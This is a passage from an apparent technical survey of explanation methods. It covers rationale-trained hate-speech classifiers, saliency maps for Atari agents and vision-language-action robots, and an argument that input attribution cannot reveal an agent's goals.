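When asked directly, Qwen3-4B flagged only a few verdicts, and those were fairer than the rest. The gradient separated the verdicts far better than either judge. This is a reasonable argument for preferring attributions over these two judges, but neither was among the strongest models of 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

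Wang and colleagues left out models that write their reasoning before answering. In those models, the attribution goes mostly to the written reasoning instead of the comment, so a low score for "Muslims" would not show that the word had little effect.

### Training on human rationales

An attribution penalty trains a network not to rely on particular words by themselves. Networks can also be trained with human rationales, which mark the words that should matter. Mathew and colleagues did this by training attention weights to match the rationales in HateXplain.

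Masked Rationale Prediction, which Kim, Lee and Sohn introduced in 2022, trains a network in two stages. The network first receives posts with the rationale labels missing for some words, and learns to predict whether annotators marked those words. It then learns to classify whole posts in the usual way. Human rationales shape what the network learns in the first stage, but its final attention weights don't have to match them.

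Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, train the attention weights directly, in a method called Supervised Rational Attention. BERT has 144 attention heads, each of which computes its own set of attention weights. The method takes one head and looks at the weights it gives to each word when it updates the marker at the start of the text, whose final vector determines the label. For offensive and hateful posts, it adds a penalty:

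loss = classification loss + α · average of (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the attention weight of word i, and rᵢ is 1 if at least half of the annotators marked the word and 0 otherwise. If five words of a ten-word post are marked and the attention is equal across all ten, the average squared difference is 0.41. If the attention is split equally among only the five marked words, the difference falls to 0.32. It cannot reach zero, because the attention weights add up to 1, while the targets add up to 5.

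The next table compares the methods on HateXplain, using attention weights as the explanation for every method. As before, IOU F1 measures overlap with the human rationales, and comprehensiveness tests faithfulness. Subgroup AUC measures how well the model separates toxic from normal posts when both mention a social group; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Macro F1 | IOU F1 | Comprehensiveness | Subgroup AUC |
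|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.762 |
| BERT with the attention training of Mathew and colleagues | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.807 |
| Masked Rationale Prediction | 0.699 | 0.141 | 0.479 | 0.815 |
| Supervised Rational Attention | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.417 | 0.714 |

Supervised Rational Attention overlaps by far the most with the human rationales, but has the lowest comprehensiveness and subgroup AUC. Masked Rationale Prediction hardly improves the overlap but scores best on the other three measures. A developer who wanted a fairer classifier would choose Masked Rationale Prediction, even though its highlights are less convincing.

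Training on rationales can also counteract the attribution penalty. Annotators often mark the group name in hateful posts, so the network learns to attend to the same words whose scores Kennedy and colleagues pushed towards zero. Supervised Rational Attention uses rationales only from offensive and hateful posts, which may have contributed to its low subgroup AUC. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the other two methods also learned from marked group names and their subgroup AUC rose.

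### Comparing the methods

Muscato and colleagues ran Masked Rationale Prediction and Supervised Rational Attention under the same protocol and varied how they combined the annotators' labels and rationales. Masked Rationale Prediction had the highest accuracy against the majority label, and Supervised Rational Attention had the best overlap with human highlights. Training Supervised Rational Attention on the annotators' split votes instead of the majority label raised its score for matching those votes from 0.64 to 0.70.

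One result raises doubts about what the overlap measures. On HateXplain, Supervised Rational Attention reached an IOU F1 of 0.557 after training on randomly sampled words, slightly above the 0.539 it reached with the majority's rationales. Muscato and colleagues do not say exactly where the random words came from. The result is less surprising if they sampled them from words that at least one annotator had marked. The result did not recur in Portuguese, where random words gave 0.373 and the majority's rationales 0.716. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so small differences between versions mean little.

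*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) changed what the annotators marked. Two experts read 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments and marked the words that expressed a moral judgement, for example about harm, fairness or loyalty. The researchers then trained the attention of BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, to match their markings.

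IOU F1 rose from 0.76 to 0.84, and accuracy rose from 90.3 to 91.1 per cent, or about six more correct classifications among 700 test comments. Comprehensiveness fell from 0.17 to 0.15, and all three fairness scores fell slightly. Lower comprehensiveness usually means that the highlighted words mattered less to the classification, though Vargas and colleagues interpret it as a sign of more concise explanations. They acknowledge that better agreement with human rationales does not consistently make a model fairer.

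### Different reasoning or only different highlighting

When Eilertsen and colleagues raised α from 0 to 100, the overlap between the network's highlighting and human rationales rose from 0.02 to 0.57. Classification performance changed little, with macro F1 about the same and subgroup AUC between 0.71 and 0.72. The training worked about equally well on any attention head in the upper half of the network, which suggests that a head can learn to reproduce human highlights regardless of its role in the classification.

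In experiments by Vargas and colleagues, a multilingual version of BERT labelled only 53 per cent of comments correctly in a dataset where half are offensive, barely better than chance. Its attention nevertheless had an IOU F1 of 0.82, higher than the 0.76 of BERTimbau, which labelled 90 per cent correctly. Neither model's attention had been trained on rationales. Overlap with human highlights is therefore very weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise hate speech.

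Attention training can still change the probabilities a classifier assigns. Eilertsen and colleagues describe a hateful post that compares refugees to rabid foxes in a chicken coop. Ordinary BERT gave "hate speech" a probability of 7 per cent, and the network with trained attention gave it 39 per cent, although both labelled the post "offensive". But this is one example, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

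Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, tried to avoid the problem by keeping the explanation out of training. Their method trains the classifier to score the marked words, presented without the rest of the post, higher for the correct label than random words from the same post. They compute LIME or SHAP maps only after training.

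Some researchers object to training for plausibility because it may produce explanations that persuade people without being faithful. Resck and colleagues reply that their method changes the classifier, not the explainer. This argument holds for LIME, which uses only the classifier's outputs, so a systematic change in its maps means that the classifier now responds differently to altered texts. But the change was small. On HateXplain posts labelled hateful or normal, agreement between LIME's maps and the human rationales rose by 1.1 percentage points for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and accuracy fell by 0.8. For a simpler classifier based on word counts, agreement rose by 7.0 points, but accuracy fell by 9.4.

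## Saliency maps applied to game-playing agents

An agent's network turns a game screen into a list of numbers, so any method that scores the pixels of a photograph can also score the pixels of a screen. The first researchers to do this used plain gradients. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps generally poor and designed a form of occlusion for games.

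### Blurring part of the screen

Their agents' network has two parts, and each gets its own saliency map. The actor gives each action a probability. The critic estimates the state value, which is the return the agent can expect from the present situation.

A grey square over part of the screen would add an edge and a colour that were not there before, so Greydanus and colleagues blur the spot instead:

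altered screen = I · (1 − M) + A · M

Here I is the screen, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades out around it. Blurring the ball in Pong smears it, which leaves the network less certain where the ball is. The importance of the point is the resulting change in the output:

policy score = ½ Σ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

value score = ½ (V − V′)²

zₐ is the actor's raw score for action a before softmax, V is the state value, and the dashes mark the outputs for the altered screen. The researchers blurred the 80-by-80-pixel screen at every fifth pixel in each direction, so one map takes about 256 runs of the network.

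These agents also have a memory of earlier screens, and the blur affects only the current one. In Pong, as the agent prepared its winning shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and hardly marked the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that exploits a predictable opponent. But the agent may have remembered where the ball was heading, in which case blurring it on one screen would have little effect.

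### The hint-pixel test

The best evidence for these maps comes from agents that researchers had deliberately given a weakness. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate a strong "expert" agent in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and added a few extra pixels at the top of every screen. For some agents, these hint pixels showed the expert's most likely action, while the control agents saw random pixels.

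Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the agents with useful hints from the control agents by watching them play. In all three games, the maps showed that the agents with useful hints relied on the hint pixels, while the control agents relied on the game itself. The maps also helped many of the 31 students in a survey recognise which agent had the more robust strategy.

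Few saliency maps are tested against a known right answer, and these matched it. But the test was easy, because the hint was always in the same place and gave the answer only for the current screen, and because an agent that learns to copy an expert's choice from a screen does much the same job as an image classifier. The result shows that a map can reveal which part of the input an agent uses, but not that it can reveal what the agent is trying to do.

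The maps also helped find faults. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player must avoid ghosts, they suggested that a weak agent was not tracking the ghosts. This led the researchers to look at the rewards, and they noticed that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it, an explanation that anyone can check without trusting the map.

### Masking objects, and SARFA

Iyer and colleagues (2018) mask whole objects instead of patches. Their software finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints over it in the background colour, and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls.

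Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, argue that both methods highlight things unrelated to the chosen action. Their main example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish traps a rook and a queen with a bishop move. Taking White's own queen off the board makes every move look worse, so both methods mark the queen as important, although it plays no part in the trap. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines two quantities. Specificity is the fall in the chosen action's share of the Q-values:

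Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), where P(s, a) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ e^Q(s, b)

Here â is the chosen action, s the original situation, s′ the altered one, and the sum runs over all actions b. Relevance is high when the other actions keep their standing relative to one another:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. It compares the shares of the remaining actions, without â, before and after the change. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low if either of them is low:

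S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

An invented moment in Space Invaders shows how the three methods differ. The Q-values of "left", "right" and "stay" are 2, 1 and 0, so the agent moves left. The fourth column shows the result of applying the squared-change formula of Greydanus and colleagues to the Q-values.

| Masked object | New Q-values (left, right, stay) | Fall in Q-value of "left" | Squared change, all actions | SARFA |
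|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Alien on the left, a good target | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Shot falling towards the agent | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.48 |

SARFA ignores the score display, as intended, because masking it lowers all the Q-values equally. The falling shot is harder to judge because it is the reason the agent did not stay where it was, yet object masking gives it no importance and SARFA's relevance term lowers its score from 0.59 to 0.48. These scores make sense if the question is what makes "left" a good move, but not if it is why the agent moved left instead of staying. The same doubt applies to a black pawn in the chess example. Puri and colleagues call it irrelevant because it affects only the value of a rival move, but a piece that makes the rival move worse is a reason to choose the move that was played.

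Puri and colleagues measured SARFA's plausibility by having three strong players mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA matched their choices best. They also gave puzzles to 40 chess players, who solved 72 per cent with SARFA maps, 57 per cent without maps, 41 per cent with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and 25 per cent with object masking. The paper describes object masking as marginally better than no map, which these figures contradict. The players were looking for the best move, so the study shows that SARFA gives good hints about chess, but it is little evidence of whether people understood the program.

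Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested the faithfulness of saliency maps on four Atari games. When they randomised the network's last layer, which has the most direct effect on the choice of action, the maps produced by the method of Greydanus and colleagues changed little. The same randomisation changed the maps far more after Huber and colleagues rewrote the method's formula to count only the chosen action.

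A second test started from a fully hidden screen and uncovered the pixels in the order each method ranked them. With a black cover, SARFA was best in three of the four games at finding the pixels that made the chosen action look better than the others. Plain occlusion did well at finding pixels that affected the state value. With random noise as the cover, randomly generated maps beat every method in two games at explaining the choice of action. New settings fixed this for SARFA and occlusion, but lowered their results with the black cover to about the level of random maps. Such a map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one way of altering the screen.

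### What researchers claimed from the maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps of agents, made in 11 of the papers. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

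In one of those three cases, maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so the researchers put an extra pellet next to the route. The agent went past without eating it. By contrast, another paper reported that an agent had noticed a diver and "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no experiment could disprove such a claim. Eight of the untested claims, including an account of the winning shot in Pong, come from Greydanus and colleagues.

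Atrey and colleagues propose that researchers state each claim in a fixed form:

{objects X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

A researcher can then change the game in a way that keeps R relevant and see whether the saliency stays the same. Blurring or masking pixels is unsuitable for this test because it produces screens the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games, to move objects or change the score and have the game draw the new screen. They tested three claims using gradient, blur and object-masking maps.

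In Breakout, good players knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. A saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. Atrey and colleagues then shifted the bricks sideways, and the highlighting on the tunnel grew weaker when they moved it left and stronger when they moved it right. The highlighting also changed when they mirrored the bricks, whether or not they mirrored the ball and paddle too. It therefore depended partly on where the tunnel was.

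In the game Amidar, the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. The researchers reset the score every few moments, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward in all four conditions, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern.

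In Amidar, nearby enemies seemed more salient, as if the agent had learned to spot them and keep away. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies nearer or farther.

The table gives the range of correlations for each kind of map. In the rows on enemies, a negative correlation means closer enemies were more salient.

| Correlation | Gradient | Blur | Object masking |
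|---|---|---|---|
| Altered score: change in saliency with change in reward | 0.26 to 0.29 | −0.10 to −0.02 | 0.04 to 0.27 |
| Enemies in ordinary play: saliency with distance | −0.15 to −0.06 | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.28 to 0.12 |
| Enemies moved by the researchers: saliency with distance | 0 | −0.13 to 0.13 | −0.06 to 0.04 |

The correlations are weak, but the paper sometimes makes them sound weaker than they are. It reports that only one of the four correlations between object masking and the altered score was statistically significant, but by its own figures three were. Significance means little here, though, because successive moments of a game are not independent. The paper also reports no correlation between distance and saliency for the blur maps, but in ordinary play all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were close, as the claim predicted. Most of this pattern disappeared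 when the researchers moved the enemies, which suggests that distance itself was not the cause. One object-masking figure is printed as −0.298, but the p-value beside it is 0.35, so it is almost certainly a misprint for −0.03. The table above leaves it out.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behaviour, not for explaining it. A map can suggest a claim about how the agent responds to tunnels or enemies, but many claims fit the same highlighted pixels, and only an experiment can show which is correct.

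### What defenders can reply

The survey shows that researchers had rarely tested their claims, not that the claims were wrong. The three experiments don't show how often such claims fail, either. Atrey and colleagues chose the experiments after watching for behaviour that was atypical, interesting or popular. They used two deterministic games and one training algorithm, A2C. Their agents had no memory, unlike those of Greydanus and colleagues. They call their choice of agent arbitrary and emphasise the method of testing.

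The saliency maps correctly marked the Amidar score as important, since the agent played worse whenever the researchers changed it. But the maps could not show how the agent used the score or which changes to it would harm play the most.

In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues measured how strongly the map highlighted the moved tunnel, but did not report whether the agent still aimed at it. An agent that always made its tunnels on the same side might have learned to aim only at that side, in which case the original map would have been accurate for the original screen. Distance may also be a poor measure of danger in Amidar, since a close enemy that is moving away is no threat.

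These replies defend narrower claims than the ones researchers had been making, and the narrower claims also need experiments. To test whether the agent aims only at tunnels on the left, for example, a researcher has to open one on the right and watch where the ball goes.

### Tracking attention during training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to this criticism by combining maps with experiments. Throughout training, they add up the saliency of each object's pixels and average it over the same 50 screens. They call each object's share of the total "attention", although most of their scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, not from a transformer's attention weights. Because the screens stay the same, any change in the shares must come from the network. This removes one worry about single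 maps, which may show little more than the outlines of objects.

They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. In Breakout, all the agents soon shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their play noticeably improved. Later, agents trained with DQN, the method behind the original Atari agents, and its variant QR-DQN gave about 60 per cent of their attention to the bricks, while those trained with A2C and PPO gave about 20 per cent.

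If the DQN agents really depended more on the bricks, a change to the bricks should harm them more. Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and measured

Δr = (reward after the change − normal reward) / normal reward

Δr fell towards −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, meaning they lost nearly all their reward, and stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them. QR-DQN normally scored about as well as A2C and PPO, so its scores alone would not have revealed the weakness. The finding concerns groups of ten agents, and it shows that DQN and QR-DQN relied on how the bricks look, but not what they used the bricks for.

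A second experiment used a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned no reward. The agents still gave this ball some attention, and in later trials where they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the unrewarded one.

A third experiment, with a simulated human arm that presses buttons, is less convincing. Agents paid more attention to the buttons if the buttons had moved around during training. Beylier and colleagues suggest that agents trained with fixed buttons relied too much on the feel of the arm's position. But the agents trained with moving buttons had hardly learned the task. They scored −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for those trained with fixed buttons, so the two groups differed greatly in skill as well as in attention. Moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would test the explanation more directly.

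The method also needs someone to list the objects in advance. Distances and speeds are not objects, so the method could not show whether an Amidar agent reacts to how close an enemy is.

### Robots that follow written instructions

By 2026, researchers were applying saliency maps to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint positions into movements. Some still read the maps much as the papers in the survey had. *WorldGuide* (2026) presents maps of attention weights on task-critical regions as "explaining its strong generalization" across scenes and tasks, and *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) compares designs partly by how neatly their maps cover the object and the gripper. *STAR* (2026) uses a gradient-based map to score how strongly a robot's next action depends on the pixels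 of the object it should handle.

Other studies follow the saliency map with an intervention. In *See like a Robot* (2026), gradients suggested that a robot model relied on the three-dimensional coordinates of its target. Hiding the coordinates of both the target and the robot lowered the model's success rate on eight simulated tasks from 52.9 to 42.1 per cent. Because the researchers hid both together, the drop does not show how much the target's coordinates mattered by themselves.

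*GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) tested its maps over whole tasks. Each time the simulated robot looked at the scene, software computed a new map and hid the image patches with the highest scores, and the robot acted on what was left. On 50 tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the robot's success rate was 18.8 per cent with the top 10 per cent of patches hidden. It was 65.8 per cent with the same number of random patches hidden, which indicates that the high-scoring patches contained information the robot needed.

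The maps also highlighted corners of the image that had nothing to do with the task. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to a known property of vision transformers, which store information about the whole image in patches with little detail. If so, a bright corner does not mean that the robot is using what appears in that part of the image.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared their method with maps based on attention weights, and the result depended on the test. When they hid the top 20 per cent of patches and measured only how far the next planned movements changed, the attention maps did slightly better, with a change of 15.1 against 14.8. Over whole tasks, the attention maps did much worse, because hiding their top 10 per cent still left success rates of 35.4 or 43.6 per cent, depending on the version. On a second benchmark, LIBERO, both versions of the attention maps beat the new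 method when the top 10 per cent was hidden. Agrawal and colleagues had tuned their own method on this kind of whole-task test but had not tuned the attention maps.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) divide a successful run into phases and give each input, such as the wrist camera, a Shapley value for each phase. These values measure how much the input contributes to success at the end of the task, so Kim and Park replace inputs and let the simulated robot continue from wherever its altered movements take it. In 25 of 30 tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to the next.

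Removing the inputs that this method ranked highest did more damage (a score of 0.81) than removing those that most affected the immediate action (0.67). Random choice scored 0.28. The simpler method of removing one input at a time and re-running the task scored 0.78, which was not clearly worse. Computing the Shapley values also requires many runs. A task with five phases and four inputs has 20 scores to compute, which takes 2,688 runs of the whole task with the settings Kim and Park used.

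## Why highlighting the input does not explain a course of action

Even a perfectly faithful saliency map for every step of a run can leave open what the agent was doing. The argument for this has four premises:

1. People who ask why an agent behaved as it did usually want a goal, a belief or an expected consequence, often in contrast with another course of action.
2. A saliency map reports how one action's score at one step depends on the current input.
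3. Goals, expectations and memories need not be parts of that input.
4. A series of maps does not show how one action brought about the next situation.

The argument is strong for an agent that works towards something outside its current input. It is weaker for an agent that only reacts to that input, or whose input includes its goal or history.

### A key and a door

Suppose an agent stands at a junction in a maze. A key lies two steps to the left, and a small reward worth 3 points lies two steps to the right. Beyond the key, out of view, the passage forks. Five steps down one branch is a door worth 10 points, which the key opens, and five steps down the other is a second key. Whichever way the agent turns at the junction, a gate shuts behind it, and the run ends after seven steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two choices are worth

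left: 0.9⁷ × 10 ≈ 4.8

right: 0.9² × 3 ≈ 2.4

The agent goes left. A second agent comes to the same junction, but its training gave it 3.7 points for every key it picked up and nothing for doors. It has learned that keys come in pairs, so for this agent going left is worth

left: (0.9² + 0.9⁷) × 3.7 ≈ 4.8

The small reward is worth 2.4 to it as well. Both agents have learned that a passage with no key in view leads nowhere, so masking the key lowers the score of "left" to 0 in both networks.

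| | Door agent | Key agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "left" | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Score of "right" | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Occlusion score of the key, for "left" | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Occlusion score of the small reward, for "left" | 0 | 0 |
| Next move once it has the key | Towards the door | Towards the second key |

A better attribution method would not help. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values use only a network's scores, so if two networks give the same scores for this screen and for every altered version of it, each method must produce the same map for both. Both maps are faithful, since each agent goes left because of the key. But they don't show that one agent's goal is to open the door with the key, while the other's is just to have the key.

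### What people want to know

The premise about what people want comes from psychology. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. He describes a framework by the psychologist Bertram Malle, in which people first decide whether a piece of behaviour was intentional. If it was not, they name a cause, such as a wheel that slipped. If it was, they have three kinds of explanation to choose from, which for the door agent might be:

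- a reason, meaning the desires and beliefs behind the action: "It wanted to open the door and knew that the key would do it."
- the causal history of the reason: "Its training taught it to wait for larger rewards."
- an enabling factor, which explains how the action succeeded: "The passage was clear."

Miller also found that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't state the alternative. For example, "Why did the agent go left?" may mean "Why didn't it take the reward on the right?"

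Two experiments give this premise qualified support. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people in Britain a picture of one of three household robots and asked what explanations they would expect from it for various chores. Most of the 1,800 answers credited the robot with a mental capacity such as wanting, knowing or perceiving. The share was 64 per cent for a robot with a single gripper arm and 74 per cent for an almost human-looking one.

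But "The fridge was empty" counted as one of these answers, because it implies that the robot had perceived the fridge. A saliency map could convey much the same information by highlighting the empty shelves. Only two answers explicitly mentioned an alternative action, though this does not refute Miller, who allows the alternative to be implicit. Kopecka and Such point out that the explanations people expect may not be the ones they would find most useful.

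In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), 54 people watched short animated driving scenes and explained what a blue car did. Another 382 people rated the explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions. Even when asked only to describe the car's actions, people used phrases of purpose such as "in order to" or "waited to" in 38 per cent of their answers.

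However, explanations of what had influenced the car did about as well as explanations of why it had chosen its actions. One highly rated answer cited two pedestrians waiting to cross as an influence on the car, and a saliency map could have highlighted them. Most explanations also mixed several kinds of content. Explanations of influence and of purpose both did better than descriptions of how the scene would have to change for the car to act differently. This is not evidence against Miller's point about contrast, because the question about purpose was itself contrastive, asking why the car took these actions "over different actions".

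The ratings did not depend on whether the people who wrote the explanations had been told that the car drove itself. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people readily describe machines as having goals. But every question to the raters called the car self-driving, so the study did not test whether readers judge explanations of human and machine drivers alike.

People therefore want an explanation to include the agent's goals and beliefs, but they also want to know what the agent was responding to. In scenes of 5 to 15 seconds, this is often clearly visible. A high rating shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that the car had the goal it describes.

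### One score, at one step

The premise about what a map shows follows from how the methods work, but it needs qualifying. An action's score may already take the future into account, as a Q-value does. But the score is a single total that doesn't identify the events behind it. In the maze, the 4.8 for "left" represents reaching a door in seven steps for one agent and collecting two keys for the other.

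A saliency map can also be contrastive, explaining how far the score of "left" exceeds the score of "right" instead of the score of "left" alone. This difference is about 2.4 for both agents. Masking the key changes it to −2.4, so the key gets a saliency of 4.8. Masking the small reward doubles the difference, so the reward gets −2.4. These values answer "Why didn't it take the reward?" well, because they show that the key outweighed the reward, but they don't explain what the key was for.

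Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, make the same point with the example of a cook who has just put a pot on the hob. An explanation of this action based on the input would be that the pot was full of water and the hob was free. Both facts are true and relevant, but the cook is more likely to say, "I am making pasta carbonara, and for that I need to boil water."

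### What is not in the input

In the maze, the door is not on the screen, so a saliency map of the screen cannot highlight it. The agent's learned knowledge of the door is in its weights, which input attribution does not score. Masking parts of the screen also would not reveal that an agent remembered the door from earlier, which is the same difficulty as with the ball in Pong.

An agent's goals need not be in its input, but sometimes they are. A robot may receive a written instruction, and a taxi program may receive the passenger's destination. Attribution can then score the instruction or destination like any other input. A high score shows that the goal affected the agent's choice, but not how the agent planned to reach the goal.

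### From one situation to the next

Someone could make a saliency map for each step and play the maps as a film. In the door agent's film, the key is highlighted on the floor when the agent is at the junction, and in the agent's hand a few steps later. The film does not show that the agent got the key by turning left. That is a fact about the maze, and a viewer who knows how keys work in games fills it in without noticing. In an unfamiliar task, such as running a chemical plant, the viewer may be unable to fill in the connection between steps.

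Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that researchers cannot simply apply counterfactual explanations designed for classifiers to reinforcement learning agents, because an agent has goals and plans, and its decisions are linked to one another.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use logs of an agent's runs to estimate how often it takes each action in each kind of situation and which situation follows, neither of which a saliency map shows. They define the strength of an intention as the probability that the agent will go on to bring about a given outcome. If the door agent opened the door in 95 of 100 runs from the junction and the key agent in 5, the strengths of their intentions to open it would be 0.95 and 0.05. This measure distinguishes two agents with identical saliency maps, but an outcome can also be frequent because it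 is a by-product of another goal.

### Attribution applied to the return

One reply to the argument is that attribution does not have to explain the score of an action. It can explain the return. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek worked out how to do this with Shapley values, first in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) and more fully in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). They distinguish three things to which a feature of the situation can contribute:

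- behaviour, the probability that the agent takes a given action;
- the outcome, the return the agent can actually expect;
- a prediction, an estimate of that return, such as the agent's own value function.

Shapley values require a result for every set C of known features. For behaviour, Beechey and colleagues average the agent's choices over all the situations it visits that share the known features:

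π(C) = E[ π(S, a) | S has the same values as s for the features in C ]

For the outcome, v(C) is the return the agent can expect from situation s if it follows this averaged policy whenever it is in s and its normal policy everywhere else. Withholding a feature can therefore change what the agent does, and the score reflects the consequences.

Noughts and crosses shows why the outcome and the prediction need to be explained separately. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is 0 in every position, and explaining that prediction gives every square a score of 0. This holds even in a position where the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent will lose unless it blocks. When Beechey and colleagues explained the outcome in that position, the opponent's two marks scored highest, because an agent that could not see them might fail to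 block.

Another of their examples is a car that follows road signs. The first sign has an arrow to the right and reads 10 miles, and the second has an arrow to the left and reads 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for arriving. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, a wrong turn ends the run.

| What the scores explain | First junction (arrow, distance) | Second junction (arrow, distance) |
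|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Outcome: expected return | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The first sign affects what the car does but not how well it does, and a map of its behaviour would not show that the outcome is unaffected. But the table gives the distance half the credit even though the car follows the arrows and ignores the distances, because "10 miles" only ever appears beside an arrow to the right. If one assumes instead that the car guesses whenever it cannot see the arrow, the arrow gets all the credit for behaviour and outcome, including 5 points at the second junction. The scores therefore depend on how one defines "missing", a problem that also arises when choosing a reference input.

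In the maze, this kind of attribution does better than an ordinary saliency map. Suppose each agent's return counts only the points for the door and the small reward, and the key is the only feature that can be missing. When the agents can't see the key, both go right and earn 2.4. When they can see it, the door agent earns 4.8 and the key agent earns nothing. The key therefore contributes 2.4 to the door agent's return and −2.4 to the key agent's.

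This difference is real and comes from letting the agents finish the run. But the score of 2.4 does not identify the door, because any other prize of the same value at the same distance would produce the same score. Anyone who has run the agent to the end can look at where it went instead. If we measured each agent by the rewards it was trained on, both scores would be 2.4.

Beechey and colleagues warn that their values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning, and their own work illustrates the danger. In 2023 they explained that the y coordinate mattered much more than the x coordinate to an agent driving a taxi on a grid because, without y, the taxi might try to pick up a passenger in the wrong place and incur a penalty. This explanation sounded reasonable even though, as they reported in 2025, they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates.

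Averaging the scores for single situations does not explain the whole policy either. Beechey and colleagues proved that a feature's contribution to the probability of an action always averages to zero over all the situations the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The same holds for predictions, as the bottom row of the table shows. The average for outcomes need not be zero, but Beechey and colleagues consider its meaning unclear. Exact calculation of the scores was also near its limit for Minesweeper on a four-by-four board, which has about 175,000 possible situations.

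### Agents that only react

A saliency map that highlights the arrow may fully explain why the car that follows road signs turned right. The car turned because the arrow pointed right, and any further purpose belongs to the people who built the car or put up the sign.

The door agent might be equally simple. It could have learned the habits of going to any key in view and turning towards the door branch when holding a key. "It went left in order to open the door" would then explain why training strengthened these habits, but the network would not need to represent the door as a goal. A saliency map at the junction would look the same whether or not the network represented that goal.

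Miller describes a test that goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider. Someone who acts on an intention will try another way if the first one fails. Romeo would climb a wall to reach Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn to a magnet stop at the wall. To test whether an agent is aiming for the door, one could block the usual passage and leave a longer way round, or give the agent a key before it reaches the junction. If it takes the detour, or walks past the key on the floor and goes straight to the door, this is good evidence that it is aiming for the door. If it fails, the result is less clear, because an agent that is aiming for the door may still fail if it never encountered a blocked passage in training.

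### Reading intentions from a gaze

People often guess what someone wants from where that person is looking, and they might read an agent's intentions from its saliency map in the same way. This is partly reasonable, because if a map shows that a robot's next movement depends strongly on a cup, the robot may well be about to pick it up.

But guessing from a gaze works because the observer already knows a lot about what people want and do. Someone who looks at a key probably wants to open something, not collect keys. This assumption may be wrong for an unfamiliar agent, as it would be for the key agent. A saliency map also differs from a gaze because it shows which parts of the input changed a score, rather than where someone is gathering information.

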